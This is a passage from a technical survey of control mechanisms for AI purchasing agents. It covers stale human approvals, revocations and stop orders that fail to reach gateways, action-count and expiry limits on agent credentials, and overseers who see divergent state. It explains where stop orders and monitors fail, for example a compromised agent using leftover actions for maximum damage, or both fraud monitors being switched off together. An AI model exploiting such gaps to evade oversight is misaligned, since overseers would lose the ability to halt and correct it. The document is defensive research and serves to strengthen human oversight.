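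Peng and Wu's system, MasuGate, is a gate between the agents and the tools that change things. For each request, it works out which parts of the policy state the rules will read and which the action will change. It then protects those parts from other operations until it has made the decision and applied the effect. Peng and Wu prove that this gives policy-state serializability under two main assumptions. The first is that every action the rules govern, and every other change to the policy state, passes through the gate, so the guarantee no longer holds if someone edits the ledger directly or runs an administrative script on it. The second is that the programmers who connect each tool have declared everything it reads and changes, because MasuGate can't protect a budget, for example, that they left out.

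A programmer could get the same protection by putting the check and the transfer into one serializable database transaction, but the spending rules would then sit inside the payment code. Peng and Wu made five changes to a sample rule, such as lengthening its window from a day to a week. These required changing 22 lines of trusted code when the rule was written into the transaction. With MasuGate, they required changing 4 lines of trusted code, plus 18 lines in the rule files, which the people responsible for the limits can review without reading any payment code.

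Policy-state serializability covers only finished operations. A request still waiting for human approval has no place in the serial order yet, so a system can satisfy the condition even if no human approval ever has any effect.

### Rechecking, holding and reserving

While a person considers a request, the system can handle it in three main ways. It can let other work continue and recheck the rules just before execution. It can hold the affected state, such as a budget, so nothing else can use it until the person answers. Or it can reserve the amount requested and leave the rest available.

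The table shows what each does if there is $4,000 left to spend and B tries to place an order while the overseer is considering A's $3,000 laptop order. The overseer approves A's order in every case.

| Treatment | B orders for $800 | B orders for $1,500 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Both orders go through | Both go through, $500 over budget |
| Recheck | Both go through | B's order goes through and the laptops are refused |
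| Hold | B waits, then both go through | B waits and is refused |
| Reserve | Both go through without waiting | B is refused at once |

Rechecking favours whichever purchase is made first, which is rarely one that needs a person's approval. Reserving protects the approval, but B may be refused unnecessarily if the overseer then rejects the laptops. An agent could also tie up most of a budget by filing requests that are unlikely to pass. The reservation system described in *Right to History* (2026) would discourage this, because an agent whose request is rejected forfeits a fifth of the reserved cost.

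Reservations suit things that come in amounts, such as money, stock or computing capacity. They don't work for conditions such as a supplier's good standing, so a system may need to combine methods. The system in *Right to History* reserves the cost while the person decides, then rechecks the agent's permissions after an approval. A company could also divide the budget among the agents beforehand, so their purchases don't compete for the same money.

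### What the MasuGate tests found

Peng and Wu tested a MasuGate prototype on a PostgreSQL database with scripted requests and no language model. Scripting the requests let them control how often requests conflicted, but it means the results don't show how often real agents create stale authorizations.

In the first test, 256 transfers competed for a budget with room for 50. A program that checked the rule and then acted, with no protection in between, committed 79.4 transfers on average over five runs. Cedar, an existing policy engine, committed 80.8 when the application supplied the total. MasuGate, a single lock on the whole system, and a hand-written transaction each committed exactly 50 every time.

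The whole-system lock is the simplest of these, and it was also the fastest for very short operations. When the protected work took no extra time, MasuGate handled 88.9 transfers a second, about 0.87 times the lock's rate. With 10 milliseconds of protected work per operation, MasuGate handled 86.4 a second and the lock only 52.7, because MasuGate doesn't make operations on different budgets wait for one another. MasuGate's reservation mode was slower than its rechecking mode but 1.21 times as fast as the lock. The reservations brought no benefit here because these transfers needed no human approval.

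Waiting for human approval changes how the methods for protecting a shared budget compare. In a small test, one transfer waited a second for approval while 16 unrelated transfers and one competitor for the same budget arrived. Locking the whole system for that second kept the approval valid but stopped all 16 unrelated transfers. Rechecking the budget after approval let all 16 through, but the competitor took the budget first and the approved transfer failed. Two other methods, locking only the affected budget and reserving the transfer amount, each kept the approval valid and let all 16 through. The budget lock made the competitor wait about a second before refusing it, while the reservation refused it before the approval arrived.

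A larger test used 64 clients and up to 64 teams, and one transfer in ten waited a second for approval. The last three columns give the share of unrelated transfers that went through within that second.

| Treatment | Pending approvals invalidated | 8 teams | 16 teams | 64 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lock on the whole system | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Recheck | 100% | 100% | 75.0% | 18.0% |
| Hold the affected budget | 0% | 100% | 39.1% | 7.5% |
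| Reserve the amount | 0% | 100% | 56.2% | 12.4% |

The second column shows 100% because Peng and Wu built the test so that competing transfers used up the budget before any approval arrived. With a larger budget, rechecking would have refused fewer. Conflicts over budgets don't explain the fall toward 64 teams, since only unrelated transfers are counted. Peng and Wu attribute the low figures for holds and reservations to queues in the prototype and the work of coordinating through PostgreSQL. A better implementation might narrow the gap between 18.0% and 12.4%, but it wouldn't save the approvals that rechecking loses.

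The last test simulated a procurement process with limits on each agent's daily costs, each team's budget and the stock of each item. It ran 256 purchases, each with a 50-millisecond pause for the agent's reasoning, and a fifth of them also needed an approval that took one second. Peng and Wu compared MasuGate with Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit and with Omnigent, another system for applying rules to agents.

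| System | Purchases completed | Completed within the rules | Purchases with approvals | Approvals gone stale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Governance Toolkit | 71.6 | 59.0 | 14.2 | 2.6 |
| Omnigent | 107.6 | 66.2 | 20.8 | 19.2 |
| MasuGate, rechecking | 70.6 | 70.6 | 4.4 | 0 |
| MasuGate, reserving | 70.6 | 70.6 | 13.8 | 0 |

Microsoft's toolkit never exceeded the daily cost limit because it checked and charged that cost in one step before the wait, much like a reservation. It did not protect team budgets or stock this way, and in every run one team and one item exceeded their limits.

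The two MasuGate modes completed the same number of purchases, but purchases that needed approval made up about 20% of those completed under reservations, the same share as among the requests, and only 6% under rechecking. This is probably because, while those purchases waited for a person to approve them, purchases that didn't need approval used up the money. Overseers at a company that relies on rechecking may therefore spend their time approving purchases that never go through.

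### An approval of an action, or of an action in a given state

Rechecking also changes what an approval means. If a program later refuses the laptop order, it overrules the overseer if the approval was unconditional, but the refusal is consistent with the decision if the overseer approved the order on the understanding that $4,000 was left.

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) found that two widely used agent frameworks, LangChain and OpenHands, execute an approved tool call without rereading the approval policy or the outside state. In tests with five models, a relevant fact changed between the agent's request and the execution, and LangChain still applied all 28 affected writes. An approval can also go out of date without any outside change. Each model at least once sent two writes to the same support ticket together, both approved for version 7. The first write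 created version 8, and LangChain still carried out the second.

This interpretation is hard to defend in some cases. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories about flaws since fixed in three agent products. In five, an approval survived a change in the facts behind it. One user of OpenClaw, for example, could approve running a script and have the software run different contents, because someone had rewritten the file in the meantime. (The other 12 involved approvals that had never covered what the software did. Since 13 of the 17 concern OpenClaw, they can't show how common the problem is.)

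Some older tools for programmers take the strictest view, that an approval applies only to the exact state the reviewer saw. According to GitHub's *Security enhancements to required approvals on pull requests* (2023), a project can have approvals of a code change dismissed whenever there is a change to the merge base, the version of the code that the change is compared against. Terraform, which sets up cloud infrastructure, numbers every state it records. According to an explanation on HashiCorp's discussion forum, it carries out a saved plan only if the latest number matches the one in the plan.

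Checking the revision number before an approved write takes effect works well for a single file. Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes*, first showed the failure in a live coding agent. While one session's write to a file waited for approval, a second session changed the file, and the approved write then erased the newer version. In 300 scripted cases, a gate that compared the file's revision number with the approved one blocked all 160 outdated writes and allowed all 140 valid ones.

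The same strictness would not work for the purchasing ledger. At 3 writes a second, the ledger would change about 186 times between the standby's reading and the order, so every approval would be void. Tying approvals to the balance alone would void 46% of them, including many where plenty of money was left. Santos-Grueiro measured an extreme case in which 16 programs tried to change a record at once, each with permission to change the same version of it. Only one in 16 succeeded, because its write made the others' permissions out of date.

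In *Runtime Control for AI Agents*, Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues (2026) propose separating an approval, which is a recorded decision, from an allowance, which is the current permission to act on it. The system records every fact and rule that the decision relied on, and cancels the allowance if any of them changes. In their example, an AI agent at an insurer may approve claims below $5,000 on its own and approves one for $4,800. A new estimate then raises the loss to $7,200. The approval stays on file as a valid decision about the original $4,800 claim, but the payment now has to wait for a senior reviewer. An allowance stays cancelled even if the old value returns, because the decision-maker never considered what happened in between.

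Bhadane and colleagues tested their system on 42 cases they wrote themselves, with 43 proposed actions. In 15 cases, a later change invalidated an approval. A comparison system that never rechecked approvals let all 15 actions through. The proposed system held 14 and had to reverse one, which had passed the gate before the change. As the researchers acknowledge, the comparison is easy to win, because any system that rechecked the rules at execution could have caught many of the same changes.

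The share of actions sent to a person rose from 11.6% to 32.6%. Most of the cases were written to contain a fault, so the rise in ordinary work would probably be smaller. But with six agents, the purchasing overseer already spends about 27 minutes of every hour on approvals. If that load grew in the same proportion, it would reach about 76 minutes an hour, and the backlog would keep growing.

Faramesh gives the human decision the least independent force. Fatmi (2026) describes it as a mandatory gate that returns "permit", "defer" or "deny" for each proposed action. "Defer" sends the question to a person. The person's approval doesn't authorize the action. Instead, the system adds the approval to its state and the gate evaluates the action again, so the rules can still deny an action that a person has approved. An overseer who wants to make an exception to the budget therefore needs a rule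 that allows exceptions.

That seems right for limits that the overseer has no power to waive. It works less well when the overseer had reasons that no rule contains. Suppose the overseer approved the laptops because a new employee was about to start, and the employee then withdrew. The balance is still sufficient, so the recheck passes and the laptops arrive. Bhadane and colleagues note that their controller can't enforce a rule that nobody has encoded. A partial remedy is to record what the reviewer saw, as their system does, or to let the overseer attach a condition to the approval. Both work only if someone reports the change to the system.

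### Rechecks that leave a gap

Rechecking an approval protects an action only if nothing can change between the recheck and the moment the action takes effect. Santos-Grueiro tested a workflow in which one service kept the approvals and another kept the records to be changed. A program that reread both services before writing stopped every action whose approval someone had already withdrawn. But when the withdrawal came just after the reread, the write went through in all 15 runs. A single-use reservation for that exact action fixed this, because the service accepted the reservation and used it up in the same step as the write.

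Faramesh's published design may let approvals against a shared budget go out of date before they take effect. Fatmi says that the software should record spending only after the gate has answered "permit", so two different transfers could both get a permit while the total still stands at 9 credits. The prototype ties each permit to a summary of the state at the time and rejects a mismatch. This should catch the second transfer once the first is on record, but not if the two execute together. Faramesh does prevent the same action from running twice, and none did in a test with a million duplicate requests.

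An expiry date is no substitute for a recheck, as Zhang, Jing and colleagues point out. A short limit rejects approvals from people who took their time, and a long one lets through actions that a quick change has overtaken. Shraga and colleagues let the limit vary instead. Their method divides the distance from the rule's boundary by the recent rate of change. If the laptops would leave $1,000 unspent and the balance has been moving by $20 a second, the approval is good for

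$$\frac{\$1{,}000}{\$20 \text{ per second}} = 50 \text{ seconds}.$$

In the five simulators that Shraga and colleagues used, between 3.4% and 24.7% of correct approvals had become wrong eight steps later. With the variable limit, the range was 0% to 1.8%. Some of that improvement may come from blocking more actions of every kind, because the percentages count only the approvals that the method let through. The estimate also assumes that the near future resembles the recent past, but a single $1,500 order could use up the laptops' margin in the first second. The estimate is most useful where the system has no time for a fresh reading, or no source to read from.

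### Payments that cannot join a transaction

All these gates can protect a ledger, but a supplier's ordering system is harder to protect. It can't take part in the ledger's transaction, and keeping a transaction open while waiting for an outside service would block other work. Peng and Wu leave this problem to future research but outline a sequence of steps. The gate would reserve the money, save a record of what it is about to do, and send the order with an identifier that stops the supplier from processing it twice. It would then spend the reserved money, release it, or set it aside, depending on what the supplier reports.

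Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Approved Actions*, consider an agent that pays a supplier's invoice but never receives the response. If the agent tries again, it may pay twice. In their system each approval works once, and the system marks it as used before sending the payment, so a crash can't make the approval usable again. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) applies the same caution to the budget, keeping the money charged until the outcome is known. As a result, a failed payment may lock up money that nobody has spent.

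If an action turns out to be unjustified after it goes out, the company can try to compensate for it, for example by cancelling the order. *AtomicFaaS* (2026) lists three ways compensation falls short of undoing a database transaction: others can see the effect until the compensation runs, some effects, such as emails, are irreversible, and the result is only roughly equivalent to the original state. The first is a particular problem for a team of agents. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) describes one branch of a job acting on a temporary reservation that another branch later cancels, which leaves the same kind of orphaned work as Khan's causal cascade.

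Delaying external actions prevents some stale approvals from causing harm. *Cordon* (2026) describes an outbox where emails, payments and other external actions wait until the system has validated the work and has any approval it needs. If an approval goes stale while the action is in the outbox, the system can still cancel the action. It can't do so after release, so the final check has to come as late as possible. Even then, the state may change while the action is on its way to the supplier, as happened with the one action that Bhadane and colleagues' system had to reverse.

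The final check also needs a current source. If the gate rechecked the laptops against the standby instead of the primary, it would sometimes read an outdated balance, just as the overseer does. Reading the primary solves this for the balance, but not for facts that originate elsewhere. Bhadane and colleagues' guarantee covers only changes that have reached their log. If the supplier has raised the price of the laptops to $4,500 but the notice hasn't arrived, the gate will read $4,000 in the budget and an approved price of $3,000, and let the order through.

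## Stop orders and revocations that have not reached every copy

When the overseer orders agent B to stop, the order becomes an entry in the primary copy of the ledger. B can keep working until the software that carries out its tool calls receives the order and starts refusing them. That software is often a gateway, a program that checks an agent's permission before passing a call on to a tool. Gateways usually keep their own copies of the permissions so they can respond quickly, so the stop order has to reach every gateway B can use. A gateway that has missed the order will keep allowing B's calls as before. This makes a missed stop more dangerous than a stale approval, which lets only one outdated action through.

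### Six stages of a revocation

*Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) divides the withdrawal of a permission into six stages. The table shows how they apply to B if the company has one gateway for orders and one for payments, and a program called a receiver passes notices to both.

| Stage | Condition | For agent B |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | The authority has recorded the revocation | The primary lists B as stopped |
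| C1 | The sender has saved a signed notice in its queue | The notice is ready to go out |
| C2 | The other side has acknowledged the notice | The receiver has replied "accepted" |
| C3 | A receiver has checked and stored the notice | The notice is on the receiver's disk |
| C4 | Every gateway has started refusing the permission and returned a receipt | Both gateways refuse B's calls |
| C5 | No forbidden effect has occurred through any gateway during a set period | No order or payment from B has gone through |

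Let $G(e)$ be the gateways that might accept permission $e$, and $W$ the period of observation. The revocation is complete if

$$C0(e) \wedge \bigwedge_{g \in G(e)} \big( C4(g,e) \wedge C5(g,e,W) \big).$$

This condition omits stages C1 to C3 because they show only that the notice is making progress. The evidence for C5 has to come from outside the gateway, such as from the supplier's list of orders, because a gateway that wrongly lets a call through may also misreport it.

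Evidence that ends at C3 cannot establish that a revocation is complete. Consider two runs in which the authority, the sender and the receiver record exactly the same things. In the first, every gateway gets the notice and refuses B. In the second, the receiver fails to pass the notice to the payment gateway, and B makes a payment. A program that reads only the records up to C3 has the same input in both runs, so it must give the same answer. Answering "complete" would be wrong in the second run, while answering "not complete" would mean the program could never confirm a revocation that worked. Confirming completion therefore requires either evidence from the last two stages or a stronger assumption, such as that a gateway refuses all calls when it has received no recent message from the authority.

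### Acknowledged but not enforced

Liu, Yu and Zhang reproduced the bad run on 16 machines in Amazon's cloud. Keycloak, an open-source identity server, sent each revocation to two receivers, and each receiver served four gateways. A firewall rule blocked only the notices from one receiver to its gateways. The researchers then sent 225 tool calls, each of which would create a file or add a row to a database.

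The blocked receiver acknowledged the revocation and stored it. Its four gateways still let through all 112 calls they received, and all 112 took effect. When the researchers removed the block, the gateways refused every call. The researchers ran 30 rounds, then another 30 on a fresh set of machines, and 112 calls got through each time.

The experiment can't show how often such failures happen, because the researchers chose which half of the system to cut off. That half handled 112 of the 225 calls. During the experiment, nothing upstream gave any sign of trouble. Ordinary retries would not have helped, because Keycloak had already marked the notice as delivered. The sender could repair such a failure by keeping each notice pending until the gateways' own receipts arrive.

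The researchers also tried this on a live agent, GPT-4.1 mini, which worked on ten file and database tasks from the MCPMark benchmark. They revoked its permission just after its first tool call.

| | Revocation reached the gateways | Revocation stopped at the receivers |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 20 | 20 |
| Later calls | 31 | 344 |
| Calls let through | 0 | 344 |
| Changes to files or data | 0 | 145 |

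A working revocation would have blocked fewer than 344 calls, because the agent made far fewer calls when the gateways refused them. The agent was also poor at the tasks. Only 4 of 60 runs, a total that includes 20 further runs without any revocation, passed the benchmark's check. A more capable agent might have changed more in the same number of calls.

Receipts from every gateway are better evidence of a completed revocation than a stored notice, but they are not enough. Liu, Yu and Zhang wrote a monitor that waits for both receipts and observed effects, and compared it with simpler rules on eight test cases, only one of which was a completed revocation. A rule that accepted C3 as completion wrongly passed all seven incomplete cases, and one that accepted C4 wrongly passed five. In some of those five, a forbidden effect had already occurred, and in others nobody had finished checking for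 one. The monitor made no errors, though the researchers had designed the cases to test it. It also covers only the gateways on its list, so if the company has forgotten a third gateway, the monitor can report a complete revocation while B is still using it.

### Limits on what an agent can do after revocation

A revocation that fails to arrive does less harm if permissions expire on their own. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) calculates how many unauthorized actions an agent can take under several arrangements. Suppose the agent takes $v$ actions per second and the authority revokes its permission at time zero.

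- If the authority sends out a notice that takes $d$ seconds to arrive, the agent can act for $d$ seconds, so it takes at most $vd$ actions.
- If the agent's credential (the token that proves its permission) simply expires $T$ seconds after issue, the worst case is a credential issued just before the revocation. The limit is $vT$.
- If the credential covers $n$ actions and the agent must then ask for a new one, say the agent has used $k$ of them when the authority revokes. It has $n-k$ left, and the authority refuses the renewal. Since $n-k \le n$, the limit is $n$ at any speed.

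Parakhin simulated an agent that takes 100 actions per tick, the simulation's unit of time. The last column gives the same limits for purchasing agent B, which takes one step every 3.75 seconds.

| How the permission ends | Limit | Simulated agent | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| By notice | $vd$ | 500 (5 ticks) | 2 (5 seconds) |
| By expiry | $vT$ | 6,000 (60 ticks) | 16 (60 seconds) |
| By count | $n$ | 50 | 50 |

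The simulated figures match the formulas exactly because nothing in that scenario was random. They confirm the arithmetic, but they don't test whether real gateways would behave this way.

For an agent as slow as B, a count of 50 is the loosest of the three limits. A count allows fewer actions than an expiry time only if $n < vT$, and B needs more than three minutes to take 50 steps. Expiry was also stricter in another of Parakhin's scenarios, where agents acted in about half of all ticks and their credentials had 20 ticks left when the authority revoked them. Expiry allowed 29.9 unauthorized actions on average, and a count of 60 allowed 32.3. Parakhin recommends counts for agents that take more than about ten actions a second. A language model rarely acts that fast by itself, but in a single step it can start a script that sends thousands of requests. A gateway should therefore count requests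 rather than the model's steps.

A smaller $n$ makes the agent renew its permission more often. If a renewal takes as long as one action, renewals add 2% to the agent's work when $n$ is 50 and 10% when $n$ is 10. A small $n$ is more practical for slow agents, because each renewal is short compared with their actions. If B takes a tenth of a second to renew after every ten steps, the renewals add less than 0.3%.

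The count applies to each permission separately. If an agent holds $m$ permissions with $n$ actions each, it can use up every one of them after the revocation, for a total of

$$\underbrace{n + n + \dots + n}_{m \text{ permissions}} = mn .$$

If B may order, pay, email suppliers and edit the supplier list, with a limit of 50 actions for each, it can take up to 200 actions after the overseer orders it to stop. Any helper agents to which B has passed a permission have their own limits, which add to that total. To keep the total near 50, the company could allow 12 actions per permission, but permissions would then need renewing more often.

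The limit also assumes that renewals go to an authority that knows about the revocation. Suppose instead that B renews its permission at a copy of the authority's records that is $L$ seconds behind. Until the copy catches up, it keeps granting renewals, and B may have just received a full count when it does. The limit then becomes

$$vL + n ,$$

and speed matters again. With a lag of 5 ticks, Parakhin's fast agent could take 550 actions instead of 50.

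None of these limits measures harm. The purchasing agents can place orders below $2,000 without approval, so ten leftover actions could cost almost $20,000. Parakhin acknowledges that a compromised agent could use its remaining actions where they do the most damage. A limit in dollars, like the reserved amounts that protect pending approvals, would suit the ledger better than a count. Revocation also doesn't remove what an agent has read from its context, so if B has seen the suppliers' confidential prices, it still has them after losing every permission.

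### Credentials that are already out

*Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) measures how fast a revocation takes effect at a gateway that nearly everything depends on. The gateway is a broker that can change a company's cloud systems, so that agents hold no standing credentials. When an agent submits an approved action, the broker checks that the approval is still valid, obtains a short-lived credential for that action only, and carries out the action.

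The broker polls a central service for new revocations every 5 seconds. In the tests, it took at most 5.2 seconds after a revocation to start refusing every affected request, and 2.6 seconds on average. The average is about half the polling interval, as expected when revocations come at random times. Polling every second would probably cut the maximum to about 1.2 seconds but send the central service five times as many queries.

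These times end when the broker starts refusing new requests, which is stage C4 for the broker alone. A credential the broker obtained just before then stays valid for up to 60 seconds on Kubernetes and up to 900 seconds on Amazon's cloud, the shortest lifetime Amazon offers. It covers only the approved action, and agents don't normally have access to it, but a leaked one could still work almost 15 minutes after the overseer's order.

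Revocation also voids every outstanding approval, because each approval carries the number of the period in which it was issued and the authority revokes by moving to the next number. If the overseer used this to stop B, then C and D would have to get their pending purchases approved again. An overseer may want this in an emergency, when it isn't yet clear which agents are involved.

### Work that outlives a cancelled task

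Suppose B asks a payment service on Wednesday to pay a supplier on Friday. On Thursday the overseer cancels B's task. B's program ends, the authority revokes B's credential, and the screen shows that B has stopped. The payment still goes out on Friday, because the service doesn't check B's permission again after accepting the job.

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) explains why work so often continues after a cancellation. In the two main standards for connecting agents, the Model Context Protocol (for tools) and A2A (for other agents), a cancellation is a request that the receiving system tries to honour. Its success can't be guaranteed because the remote work may already be irreversible. Ending a program doesn't stop the jobs it has placed in other systems' queues, and revoking a credential doesn't necessarily revoke others derived from it. Khan's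 July 2026 audit of agent frameworks, *Stop Means Stop*, likewise found that pauses and cancellations did not always stop effects already under way.

The payment service may also be working for C, whose permission is still valid, so deleting everything that B touched would go too far. Zhu and Wang therefore define a stop relative to an authorization root, the original grant from which a chain of permissions derives. The system reaches *root-scoped quiescence* when nothing can produce a new effect by relying on the retired grant. Reaching that state takes four steps.

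1. The authority retires B's grant in its own records, which prevents anyone from issuing new permissions under it. It also fixes a list of every system where work under the grant could have an effect, and a list of the messages still in transit.
2. Each system on the list sets up a fence. From that moment it refuses any action that relies on the retired grant.
3. Each system accounts for all the work that B started there. It has closed the job, proved that it accepted the action before the fence, or moved the job to another valid permission, such as C's.
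4. A coordinator matches the messages. Each one must have ended in exactly one way, with the recipient accepting it, refusing it or letting it expire.

Without the last step, two systems could both correctly report that they have no work for B while a message carrying such work is in transit between them. Consistent cuts address the same problem.

The resulting certificate accounts for any work that systems accepted from B between the retirement of the grant and their own fences, and it rules out any more. B may therefore have had effects after the overseer's order. The certificate doesn't show that the whole team is idle, that anyone has reversed B's earlier payments, or that B's half-finished purchases are in good order.

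There are three possible verdicts. "Quiescent" means all the evidence is present and consistent. "Not quiescent" means someone has found live work, such as Friday's payment. "Indeterminate" means the evidence is incomplete or contradictory, for example because the payment service hasn't answered. An indeterminate verdict never becomes a success just because time has passed, the coordinator has tried many times, or the agent reports that it has stopped. The overseer should treat it as a stop that may have failed and, in this case, phone the payment service.

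Zhu and Wang ran their protocol through 17 test cases without any outside services. A scheduled action still took effect in two cases that used only cancellation and in one that retired the grant without setting fences. The system blocked it in the two cases with fences, and also after a restart and when an outdated process retried it. These tests can't show how often the verdict would be "indeterminate" in practice. That verdict could be common, because a supplier whose system offers no fence and no way to look up a job's status can never provide the evidence for a positive verdict.

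### Revoked facts in agents' memory

A revocation can reach a copy and still have no effect if the software that reads the copy ignores the revocation. Suppose the company lowers the limit for orders without approval from $2,000 to $500. Many memory systems for agents keep the old rule and mark it as no longer valid, so that an auditor can see which rule applied when. An agent that looks up order limits may then get both rules without the mark.

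Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested five such systems with nine pairs of rules and nine models. In each pair, the revoked rule allowed something harmful that its replacement forbade. Two systems, Graphiti and mem0, returned the revoked rule in all 81 combinations and ranked it above the current one. Graphiti did so with its default settings, but mem0 did so only after the researchers changed a setting that normally hides expired records. Shen and colleagues suggest that revoked rules ranked higher because their wording tended to be more absolute, which similarity search favours.

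With these two systems, the agents took the harmful action in 699 of 1,620 trials, or 43%. Rates for individual models ranged from 15% to 60%, and more capable models were not reliably safer. Telling the models to disregard outdated facts lowered the overall rate only to 37%, because nothing in the text they received showed which rule was outdated. When a filter removed revoked records before they reached the model, the agents took the harmful action in none of 1,620 trials.

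The filter works only if the system has recorded the revocation and makes that status visible to others. A third system, Zep, returned revoked records without ever including their status. When the researchers announced a change of rule in ordinary prose instead of entering it in the system's own format, Graphiti recorded the revocation in four of the nine cases, Zep in six, and the other three systems in none. An overseer who replaces a rule by writing a message to the team may leave both the old and new versions in the team's memory.

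Expiry times and action counts don't protect against this error, because the agent's credential is valid and the agent is mistaken about what the company now allows. A gateway that enforced the $500 limit itself would catch the error regardless of what the agent remembered.

### OpenAI's 35-second limit

OpenAI has published a time limit for its own stop orders. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets out its safeguards for research, staff use and public release. For research, OpenAI has a central stop system, described in its *Control Room*, that halts a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause the job. The system covers all research work that runs a model, including training, evaluation and data processing. Output also stops if the control system itself goes down.

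The 35-second delay is replication lag. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, each job needs authorization for every new request to a model, and the component that grants it relies on a cache that can be out of date. OpenAI aims to make the stop immediate.

The model is a good gateway for the check because an agent can't plan another step without model output, whichever tools it uses. At 3.75 seconds per step, an agent could take about nine more steps in 35 seconds. The 35-second limit doesn't include the time a monitor or a person needs to notice a problem and decide to intervene. It also doesn't cover the effects of earlier output. A script that an agent has already started, or a job waiting in another system's queue, can continue without further model output. Nor does the limit cover customers' use of OpenAI's models, because those services run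 on a separate architecture with their own shutdown procedures.

### An agent cut off from its authority

If the network fails between B's gateway and the authority, the gateway has no way to determine whether the overseer has sent no order or has sent one that can't get through. As Liu, Yu and Zhang point out, no protocol can get word of a change to an unreachable gateway. The company has to decide beforehand whether a gateway that loses contact will halt B or let B continue on its old permission.

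He and Yu's broker refuses every request once its record of revocations is more than 5 seconds old, and accepts requests again only when it can reach the central service. In 1,000 simulated test cases, it let no unauthorized action through. But a network failure of more than a few seconds stops all the agents, including those that nobody wanted to stop, and anyone who can disrupt the network can stop them too. A sudden halt can also do damage. If B is stopped after paying a supplier but before entering the payment in the ledger, the recorded balance stays too high until someone notices, and another agent may spend money that is already gone.

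In Parakhin's design, the agent continues until its remaining actions run out. Short interruptions therefore do no harm, and the number of unauthorized actions stays within the count, but the count doesn't limit when the agent can use those actions. If B has 12 actions left when the connection fails, it may use them a week later, and until then the overseer can't be sure that B has finished. If the credential has an expiry time and the gateway enforces it, the overseer knows that the credential is void once that time has passed, with an allowance for differences between clocks, even if no receipt has arrived.

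A permission can have both limits and end at whichever comes first, which allows at most

$$\min(n,\, vT)$$

unauthorized actions. With a count of 10 and a lifetime of 60 seconds, B could work through an outage of about half a minute if it had just renewed its permission, and the overseer would know within a minute of the last renewal that B had no authority left.

A system can also halt some actions and continue others. Liu, Yu and Zhang recommend no single policy, and Parakhin assigns stricter methods to financial operations than to bulk updates of records. For the purchasing team, payments should probably halt as soon as the gateway loses contact, because a late payment usually costs less than one the supplier won't return. B can keep comparing prices throughout the outage.

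## Overseers who see different states

Suppose the purchasing company hires a second overseer. The first overseer's screen shows the standby with the 5-second lag, and the second's shows the one with the 12-second lag. At 10:00:30 on the morning of the laptop order, the primary's balance is $200. The first overseer sees $3,200 because A's order hasn't reached that screen yet, and the second sees $4,000 because neither A's order nor B's has reached theirs. The two overseers hold divergent views, meaning that they see different values for the same item at the same time.

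Both views are also stale, but views can be stale without diverging. At 10:00:24 both screens showed $4,000 while the primary held $3,200, so the overseers agreed and were both wrong. Two overseers can discover a divergence by talking, but they can't tell from the balances alone who is behind. Purchases lower a balance and refunds raise it, so either $3,200 or $4,000 could be the later figure.

If both copies accept changes, each may have entries that the other lacks, so neither overseer is simply behind the other. Suppose a network failure separates the copies, and the first overseer stops B on one copy while the second approves a purchase by B on the other. Someone then has to decide how to combine the copies.

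### Telling who is behind

One way to avoid this is to send every change through a single primary that numbers the changes. Khan models the primary as a list that only grows, where each write adds an entry and raises the version number by one. Khan proved that two reads of the primary with the same version number return the same value, because nobody wrote anything between them. If two overseers read different values from the primary, their version numbers must therefore differ, and the one with the lower number is behind. The guarantee doesn't cover reads from a lagging standby, which in Khan's counterexample returns an empty value while the primary returns 10.

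A standby that replays the primary's entries in order can also keep their numbers. The purchasing overseers could then settle their disagreement by comparing the number of the last entry on each screen. Khan's theorem applies to a model with one item and one primary, and does not cover stores that merge changes from several copies.

Entry numbers also depend on an honest server. A compromised one could show the first overseer a stop order for B as entry 812, and show the second overseer an order for pens under the same number. A guarantee called fork consistency limits this deception. Every entry $e_n$ comes with a hash, a short fingerprint that also depends on all the earlier entries:

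$$h_n = H(h_{n-1}, e_n).$$

Each user signs every entry along with a hash of the history they have seen. After the server shows the overseers different versions of entry 812, the two overseers' hashes no longer match. If the server later passes the second overseer an entry signed by the first, the second overseer's software will detect the mismatch. To avoid detection, the server has to hide each overseer's later actions from the other forever. Fork consistency doesn't prevent the split, but either overseer can expose it by sending the other a single message that bypasses the server.

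Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, relies on similar comparisons. Each log publishes signed "heads", which contain the number of entries and a hash that depends on all of them. If two readers have heads of the same size with different hashes, the log has signed two conflicting histories. If the sizes differ, one reader may merely be behind, and the log can show this by proving that the smaller version is the beginning of the larger one. For a log with a million entries, the proof needs about 20 hashes. Comparing heads can't reveal a certificate that nobody logged.

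### Two overseers and the last safety monitor

Overseers can break a rule together even when their views agree. *Serializable Snapshot Isolation in PostgreSQL* gives an example of write skew at a hospital that always needs at least one doctor on call. Two transactions each find two doctors on call, and each then takes a different doctor off call, leaving none.

Suppose the purchasing company runs two safety monitors, M1 and M2, to check the agents for fraud, and at least one monitor must always be on.

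| Time | First overseer | Second overseer | Monitors running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00:00 | Sees M1 and M2 running | Sees M1 and M2 running | M1 and M2 |
| 14:00:20 | Switches off M1 for maintenance | | M2 |
| 14:00:22 | | Switches off M2 for maintenance | None |

Both overseers had the same correct view at 14:00:00. The second overseer would have missed the change even by looking again just before acting, because neither standby would have shown it by 14:00:22. A switch-off command that reread the primary would have detected that M1 was off and stopped. But if the two commands overlap, both can reread the primary while two monitors are still running, and both can then proceed.

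Like the two transfers that shared a daily limit, the commands change different items, so locking those items doesn't help. A database can instead lock what each command has read so that the other can't change it, or let both proceed and reject the second because what it read is out of date. Either method works only if the command itself reads the list of monitors, because the database has no record of what an overseer saw on a screen.

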